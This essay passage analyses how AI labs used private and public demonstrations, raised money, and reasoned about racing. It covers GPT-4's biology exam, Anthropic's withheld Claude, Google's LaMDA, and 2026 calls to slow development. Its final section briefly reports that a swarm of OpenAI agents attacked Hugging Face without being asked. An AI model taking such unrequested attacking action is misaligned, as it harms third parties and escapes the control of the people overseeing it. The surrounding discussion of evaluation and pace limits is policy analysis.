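The biology exam was a better test than some of the public matches because Gates, whom OpenAI wanted to impress, had chosen it. But OpenAI knew the subject months in advance, and the internet is full of biology questions, so Gates couldn't easily tell how many similar questions were in the model's training data.

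Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI in January 2023, reportedly worth $10 billion. The exam was not the only reason. Gates had left Microsoft's board in 2020, and the company already knew OpenAI well as an investor. ChatGPT also came out between the exam and the investment, but it can't have started the talks, because newspapers had reported in October 2022 that the two companies were in advanced talks about more money. Microsoft's own researchers were testing an early version of GPT-4 that autumn. What Microsoft saw in private was probably enough to make it want to invest more, and ChatGPT's success may then have increased the amount or settled any doubts.

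Gates compared the exam to a demonstration he had seen in 1980 of a graphical user interface, which let people use a computer through windows and icons instead of typed commands. He meant this as high praise for GPT-4. Charles Simonyi, the programmer who showed him the interface, worked at Xerox's research centre and later joined Microsoft. Gates wrote that the thinking they did after the demonstration helped set Microsoft's agenda for 15 years. Xerox lost a talented programmer, and Microsoft made a fortune from the same idea. Keeping a demonstration private limits how many companies learn from it, but one of them may still use the idea to build a successful business.

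### Anthropic's first $700 million

Anthropic's founders raised $704 million before the public could use anything the company had made. Perrigo reports in *Inside Anthropic* that Amodei and six senior colleagues left OpenAI in late 2020, and that seven more OpenAI staff soon followed. They raised $124 million in 2021. In April 2022, when Anthropic had about 40 employees and no product, it announced another $580 million. The total was more than five times what OpenAI's nonprofit had received in its first four years, even with the publicity from Dota and GPT-2.

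Anthropic's announcement of the $580 million is all about research, including work on how small language models process text, on making models more "helpful and harmless", and on sudden changes in what large models can do. It doesn't mention a chatbot or what investors had seen in private. Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, that spring, so some investors may have seen an early version. But such a large deal would have taken some time to arrange, and they may well have decided to invest before there was much to see.

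Most of the money apparently came from one company. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round, and two close colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, took part. The other named investors were Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, Jim McClave, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a nonprofit. *Prosecutors don’t want Bankman-Fried’s lawyers mentioning his $500 million investment* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2023) puts Bankman-Fried's stake at $500 million. If all of that went into the April round, it was 86% of the total.

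Some of Anthropic's early funders, including Bankman-Fried, Tallinn and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Its members were among the first to take the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. Funders like these already expected AI to become powerful, without public demonstrations such as a Go match, but they had to believe that Anthropic's founders could build it and would be careful.

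Anthropic's founders had good evidence that they could build a large language model, because they had led the work on GPT-3. Investors could read about GPT-3 in the newspapers and, by 2022, try it for a few dollars. So Anthropic raised its money without a public demonstration of its own, but it relied on the one OpenAI had already given.

Relying on a few sympathetic backers was also risky. Anthropic had taken money from Sam Bankman-Fried, but it couldn't expect more after his company FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. On the Effective Altruism Forum, readers of a copy of Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* asked why the company was releasing Claude at all, given the danger of an arms race. One of them, who wasn't certain of the dates, recalled that a limited release came about two months after the bankruptcy and a month before Google invested $300 million. Even if the dates are right,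 the order of events only suggests that Anthropic needed a product to attract new money.

The cost of training makes this more plausible. Amodei told Perrigo in 2024 that Claude 3 had cost between $30 million and $300 million to train. He expected that year's leading models to cost around $1 billion each, and the next generation would cost about $10 billion if the trend continued. By then Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion, roughly nine-tenths of it since the April 2022 round, from investors including Amazon and Google. A lab may be able to raise hundreds of millions of dollars from people who share its worries, but raising tens of billions that way would be much harder.

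### The chatbot Anthropic kept back

In *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), Anthropic explained publicly for the first time why it had held Claude back. It said that it generally didn't publish research on making AI more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. It also tried to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities", even when it published nothing about how they worked. It had therefore used Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and was releasing it now because the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

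Anthropic recognised that showing people what a model could do might itself be a problem. That worry was missing from OpenAI's announcements of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

Amodei has since talked more directly about a race. At an event in 2025, he said Anthropic had delayed the release by about six months because it wasn't sure how safe such a new technology was or whether it wanted to "kick off a race" (the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). In February 2026 he told the podcaster Nikhil Kamath that Anthropic had feared an arms race that would leave too little time to build these systems safely. He said it waited until another company had started the race, then released its own model (The Singju Post's transcript, *People by WTF w/ Dario Amodei*, 2026).

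All these explanations were given after ChatGPT's release, and no records from the summer of 2022 are public that could confirm them. Anthropic also had a practical reason to wait, since it had about 50 employees at the time and would have struggled to run a chatbot for millions of people. But if it had only wanted customers, it could have let in a few thousand users and kept a waiting list, as OpenAI had done with GPT-3. The explanations also fit what Amodei reportedly believed at OpenAI, where he had opposed selling GPT-3 because it would alert rivals.

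Amodei says the decision to delay Claude was "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic probably gave up the lead in consumer AI. Perrigo puts the likely cost in billions of dollars. These estimates assume that Claude would have become as popular as ChatGPT, which is far from certain, though Fortune reports that Claude has weaker brand recognition than ChatGPT. OpenAI released ChatGPT about three months after Amodei decided to wait, so if Claude would have set off the same frenzy, waiting delayed it by only about that long. Amodei told Perrigo that he suspected he had done the right thing but that it wasn't "totally clear-cut".

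Anthropic did much better with businesses than with consumers. According to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, it earned most of its 2025 revenue from companies that paid to use its models in their own products. A company choosing a model can test several and compare prices, so a famous name matters less to it than to someone choosing a chatbot for personal use.

Holding Claude back also helped Anthropic's reputation. Perrigo reports that many people in AI safety found Amodei more credible than other executives because of it. At the 2025 event, after the host suggested that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing, Amodei cited the delay as one example of why it wasn't. He used it the same way with Kamath, asking people to judge the company by its actions. He may be sincere, but a lab can only get this credit by telling people about its restraint. It also helps if a rival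 has since shown how valuable the unreleased system was, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

### Google's unreleased chatbots

Google publicized its chatbots but waited longer to let the public talk to them, and it lost staff over the delay. In January 2020 its researchers published a paper on a chatbot called Meena. In May 2021 Google presented a successor, LaMDA, at its annual developer conference and played conversations in which LaMDA answered as the planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane.

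Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two of the researchers behind this work, and their colleagues pressed Google to demonstrate it publicly, but Google refused several times, Entrepreneur reports. Shazeer had been at Google for most of the time since 2000 and had co-written the 2017 paper on the transformer, the network design that the GPT models use. In 2021 he and De Freitas left to found Character.AI, which let people chat with invented characters. It raised more than $150 million at a valuation of $1 billion.

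Shazeer left Google even though it let him publish, which Apple once refused to let its researchers do. Some researchers evidently want people to use what they build, and a private demonstration to executives doesn't satisfy them.

Google paid about $2.7 billion in August 2024 in a deal that brought Shazeer back. Officially, the money was for a licence to Character.AI's technology, not for the company itself. But people inside Google widely saw Shazeer's return as the main reason for the deal, according to a newspaper report that OODA Loop reproduces. De Freitas and other staff also went to Google, according to Das (2024), *Google spent $2.1 billion to ‘rehire’ top AI engineer*, which gives the $2.7 billion figure in its text despite the lower one in its headline. Google paid nearly three times Character.AI's valuation when the start-up was struggling, which is hard to explain unless it wanted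 the people.

Still, Google's decision to keep LaMDA private explains at most part of the $2.7 billion. Google made the deal at the height of a boom that ChatGPT had started, and Shazeer would have been much cheaper in 2021. He may also have left eventually even if Google had released his chatbot. All eight researchers who wrote the transformer paper had left Google by 2023, most of them to work at start-ups, and they can't all have left over LaMDA. But Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, concluded that the company had been too timid about releasing AI applications, according to International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*.

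Google probably kept its chatbot private more to protect its reputation than out of fear of a race, since a chatbot that made things up could embarrass a company that people relied on for accurate answers. Its caution still added to the competition that someone worried about a race would want to avoid. Google gained another competitor when Character.AI opened its chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT.

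### Who needs to see a demonstration?

A private demonstration works well when a few people make the decision. Gates could set his own exam, and a prospective investor can have its engineers test a model for weeks, but someone watching a match on television can't do either. Google may have decided to buy DeepMind after a private look at the Atari player, before the paper came out. A public demonstration is therefore often unnecessary for raising money from large investors, and may be less convincing than a private one.

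Labs seem able to hire their first few dozen employees without a public demonstration. OpenAI, before its first Dota match, and Anthropic both found many of their early employees among people their founders already knew. Anthropic had around 500 employees by mid-2024, but by then it had released three generations of Claude. A lab probably needs a public reputation to hire hundreds of people from outside its founders' circle.

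Consumers have to be able to see a product, and preferably use it. A general reputation also depends on the public knowing about the work. So if DeepMind wanted Alphabet's leaders to feel that its work was improving Google's image, impressing them with private demonstrations would not have been enough.

Anthropic benefited from the publicity around OpenAI's ChatGPT when it sought influence with governments. Amodei testified to the Senate in July 2023, and he and Jack Clark spent much of that year and the next building relationships in Washington. Amodei had worried about catastrophic risks for years, but Perrigo credits ChatGPT with alerting regulators to them. Anthropic could have shown Claude to officials privately in 2022, and some might have listened, but it is hard to believe that as many would have without ChatGPT in the news.

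These are only a few cases, and the companies were in very different positions. Google did not need to raise money. OpenAI could get a meeting with Gates because it was already famous, partly thanks to its earlier showcases. Anthropic's founders were known for GPT-3, and they started the company when investors had plenty of cash and language models had already proved capable.

DeepMind in 2010 is in some ways a better comparison, since it had no famous system and hardly anyone was investing in AGI. Peter Thiel still invested enough to start the lab. But by 2016, DeepMind was spending more on staff every week than Thiel had contributed in total.

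## How did the labs answer the worry about racing, and do the answers hold?

Labs could raise a good deal of money and recruit many of their staff privately, so leaders who feared a race could have kept quiet about what their systems could do. They gave several reasons for carrying on, and it is easy to think of others. Most of these reasons defend building powerful AI, and labs would need a further argument to defend publicizing it.

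### Someone will build it anyway

Altman gave this reason before OpenAI existed. In an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, he said that someone other than Google should build AI first, and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

He was probably right that AI was coming. Google and Facebook were already spending heavily and would have continued even if a few people in California had chosen not to join them. But a new lab can change when AI arrives. Suppose Google would need twenty years to build AGI on its own, but would finish in twelve if it feared a serious rival. People would then have eight fewer years to learn how to make AGI safe.

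The Manhattan Project is also an awkward precedent. Its physicists feared that Germany would get an atomic bomb first. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near one, but the project continued.

"Better us" is the weaker half of the argument because every lab can say it. OpenAI's founders distrusted Hassabis, who reportedly thought he was the scientist best placed to develop AI safely. Amodei's group later left OpenAI partly because they distrusted Altman. They can't all have been right, though they may all have been sincere. OpenAI's founders didn't trust each other for long either. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Altman that they hadn't been able to fully trust his judgement, and asked, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?"

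This argument is a decent reason to start a lab if its founders would be more careful than Google and wouldn't cause Google to speed up, but it doesn't justify public demonstrations such as a Dota match.

### A lab has to be in front to have influence

OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it needed to stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective at "addressing AGI's impact on society".

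Altman had thought along these lines from the start. In June 2015 he and Musk were planning a public letter in favour of regulation. Altman wanted to start the lab first, then release the letter with a message like "now that we are doing this", followed by his thoughts on what constraints the world needed. He suspected that more people would support it by then.

This argument does support publicity, since a leading lab that nobody has heard of can't influence many people. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes how this influence is meant to work. When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". It works better for the leading company, he writes, "but being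 ahead also accelerates the field".

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company racing towards superintelligence to lead on safety makes others race too. Amodei concedes that a company can set an example from second place, which weakens the case for being first. Mowshowitz also worries that applicants may praise Anthropic's practices because they want a job there, which would mislead its competitors about what recruits care about.

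The Charter's clause also has no natural stopping point. If several labs believe they must be at the front, each has to speed up whenever another catches up. They could all accept the argument in good faith and still produce the race that OpenAI warned about elsewhere in the Charter.

Being near the front of AI development clearly got people to listen to OpenAI, including in Congress. But before 2023 OpenAI mostly asked governments for better measurement, so it is hard to point to anything its influence had made safer by then. Anthropic, meanwhile, gained credibility among people worried about AI by holding back a chatbot.

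### Open at first, closed later

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, someone wrote to Musk that OpenAI's approach was "actually very dangerous". The released copy hides the sender's name. In interviews, Musk and Altman had been praising open-sourcing AI, or publishing its code for anyone to use. The sender said open-sourcing wouldn't solve the safety problem and might make it worse, and linked to an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex.

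Musk forwarded the email to his co-founders, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He summarised the essay as a warning about a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes very quickly from modest ability to overwhelming power. The fear was that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind.

Sutskever didn't dispute this, and wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". But he thought sharing everything was the right strategy for now, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

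OpenAI didn't entirely hide this plan. In March 2016 Brockman drafted answers for a fact checker at *Wired*, saying that OpenAI would give away its research in the short term but might later hold back a dangerous technology. He didn't mention recruitment. He also wrote that many agents with about the same capabilities could restrain any one bad actor. That may be true of people misusing AI, but in the race model, the danger is greater when the labs competing to build it are evenly matched.

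Nick Bostrom, a co-author of that model, separately considered several kinds of openness, including openness about science, source code, capabilities and goals, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). Openness about goals and safety techniques seemed good to him in both the short and the long run. Openness about science, code and possibly capabilities could make the competition so close around the time advanced AI arrives that a lab could win only by skipping any precaution that slowed it down. But he thought the short-term effects of openness were mostly good, so he partly agreed with Sutskever.

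Bostrom's distinctions are useful because the labs treated these kinds of openness very differently:

| System | Method | Code or model | What it could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Published | Withheld | Shown in a televised match |
| GPT-2, 2019 | Published | Released over nine months | Shown at once |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Published | Licensed to Microsoft | Shown by users |
| AlphaFold, 2020 | Published after seven and a half months | Released with the method | Announced at once |
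| Claude, 2022 | Mostly unpublished | Withheld | Kept quiet until 2023 |

DeepMind and OpenAI sometimes withheld their code or models, but they continued to show people what their systems could do. Sutskever had planned to stop sharing the science but didn't say whether OpenAI should also stop giving demonstrations.

Each lab also decides for itself when "later" has come, and its models usually become dangerous and valuable at about the same time. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size and training details, citing both competition and safety. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason counted. By then, competitors had already learned from the earlier papers, which could not be taken back.

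### Games are harmless

A program that plays Go can't hurt anyone, even if a rival copies it. None of OpenAI's released emails contains this argument, perhaps because it seemed too obvious to state.

But OpenAI's leaders thought work on games could lead toward AGI. Sutskever's June 2017 update has a section called "Self play as a key path to AGI". A month later he predicted that researchers would find the algorithm for AGI by experimenting "in a competitive multiagent simulation", which roughly describes Dota. If he believed this, he should have expected a successful Dota bot to show rivals part of the way to AGI.

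He was only partly right. GPT-3 learned by predicting text, not by playing against itself, and a company that copied the Dota project exactly would not have built a chatbot. But some of the methods carried over. OpenAI trained its Dota bots with a reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO, and later used PPO to make its language models, including ChatGPT, better at following instructions. The algorithm that Sutskever said DeepMind had borrowed for its simulated athletes in 2017 was an older version of PPO.

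The lesson about scale carried over too, but rivals could have learned it without watching a match. OpenAI itself was learning from competitors' papers while it prepared its demonstration. In a July 2017 letter, which OpenAI has published, Sutskever credited Google with using about a hundred times the normal amount of computing to design an image classifier, and Facebook with showing how to spread one training run efficiently across 256 graphics chips.

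The games themselves were harmless, and the matches probably taught other labs less than the published research did. But the matches were still a risk by OpenAI's own standards, given what its leaders thought self-play would lead to.

### The public should see what is coming

One argument for publicizing what AI can do is that the public will have to live with it, and it would be wrong for a few companies to build it in secret. Secrecy would also leave governments unprepared. OpenAI's staff came closest to making this argument when they defended the GPT-2 announcement.

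Early warning is only useful if people can do something with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense for this reason. He writes that the models were then so weak that studying their alignment (whether they reliably do what people want) was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right about 2023, researchers could have done even less with a warning from AlphaGo in 2016.

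Governments are different because they need years to pass laws and hire people who understand the subject, so they might have made good use of a warning in 2016. But a Go match showed them only that AI was improving. Systems that people could use themselves did much more to make AI a public issue, so the argument is fairly good for GPT-3 and ChatGPT but poor for exhibition matches.

### Did anyone weigh racing before a showcase?

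The released emails contain no discussion of whether a particular demonstration would make a race worse. The closest they come is in July 2017. Musk and Brockman agreed on July 13 to stage the first Dota match, and on July 21 Musk sent Brockman and Sutskever a news story about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop," he wrote, and suggested that this might be another reason to change course.

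Brockman agreed completely, but he was thinking of the planned move to a for-profit company. He added that OpenAI would eventually become a "government project", and put question marks for the date. The legible part of his reply doesn't mention the match, which OpenAI held three weeks later. Musk may have been thinking of spies, who would learn far more from OpenAI's computers than from watching a match on stage.

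OpenAI's leaders sometimes asked their safety staff about a plan. In January 2018, Altman asked them about the plan to sell digital tokens, and he meant to consult everyone else the next day because he thought their support was important. The released emails show no similar consultation about a match. This is weak evidence that none took place, since the emails are incomplete, but the safety team would have been the obvious people to ask.

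The founders had also planned a safeguard before the launch. In November 2015 Altman proposed a bylaw requiring the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity. Such a rule could have covered a language model but not a match, because OpenAI could play a match without releasing anything.

Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 is the only case from these years in which someone at a lab says that fear of a race changed what the public saw. Anthropic gave this explanation itself, after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 because of concerns about misuse.

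### What the same people say now

In September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies to slow down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that governments then seek agreement with countries such as China.

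Altman said publicly that he agreed. The day before the essay appeared, Bloomberg had reported that he told staff OpenAI was open to slowing down but he worried competitors wouldn't coordinate, according to Devor's *Anthropic CEO calls for global AI slowdown to prevent internet ‘swarm’ threat*. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but said companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In 2017, Musk had suggested making OpenAI's Dota demonstration more of a spectacle.

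People still use Altman's 2015 argument, but with a different rival. In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei writes that stopping or pausing AI is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump had already rejected a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins".

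Anthropic has made some changes on its own. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future models, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90. It also delayed training its next model from November to January and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days almost laughable. He had compared Amodei's first essay to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 when the only safe thing is to stop. After the second essay, he thought he should have said 85 instead of 50.

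Alberto mentions another suspicion, that the September essay was marketing before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. A limit on the pace would also suit a company that is already ahead. But Anthropic presumably loses revenue by holding back models it could sell, so this is more than talk, though 14 days is very little.

Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI has also decided to publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, even though this information is commercially sensitive.

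Publishing measurements of AI systems is a form of openness about capabilities, which Bostrom was unsure about. Rivals learn how far ahead or behind they are, and the race model suggests that this is dangerous when they are close. On the other hand, governments can't set a limit without some agreed measure, and a graph of perplexity is probably less likely to excite investors than a Dota match.

OpenAI also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other labs followed similar standards. It had paused work on its most capable models in September at what it called a "real competitive cost". In 2019, when Altman and Amodei still worked for the same company, Askell and colleagues had put trust between developers first on their list of conditions for avoiding a careless race.
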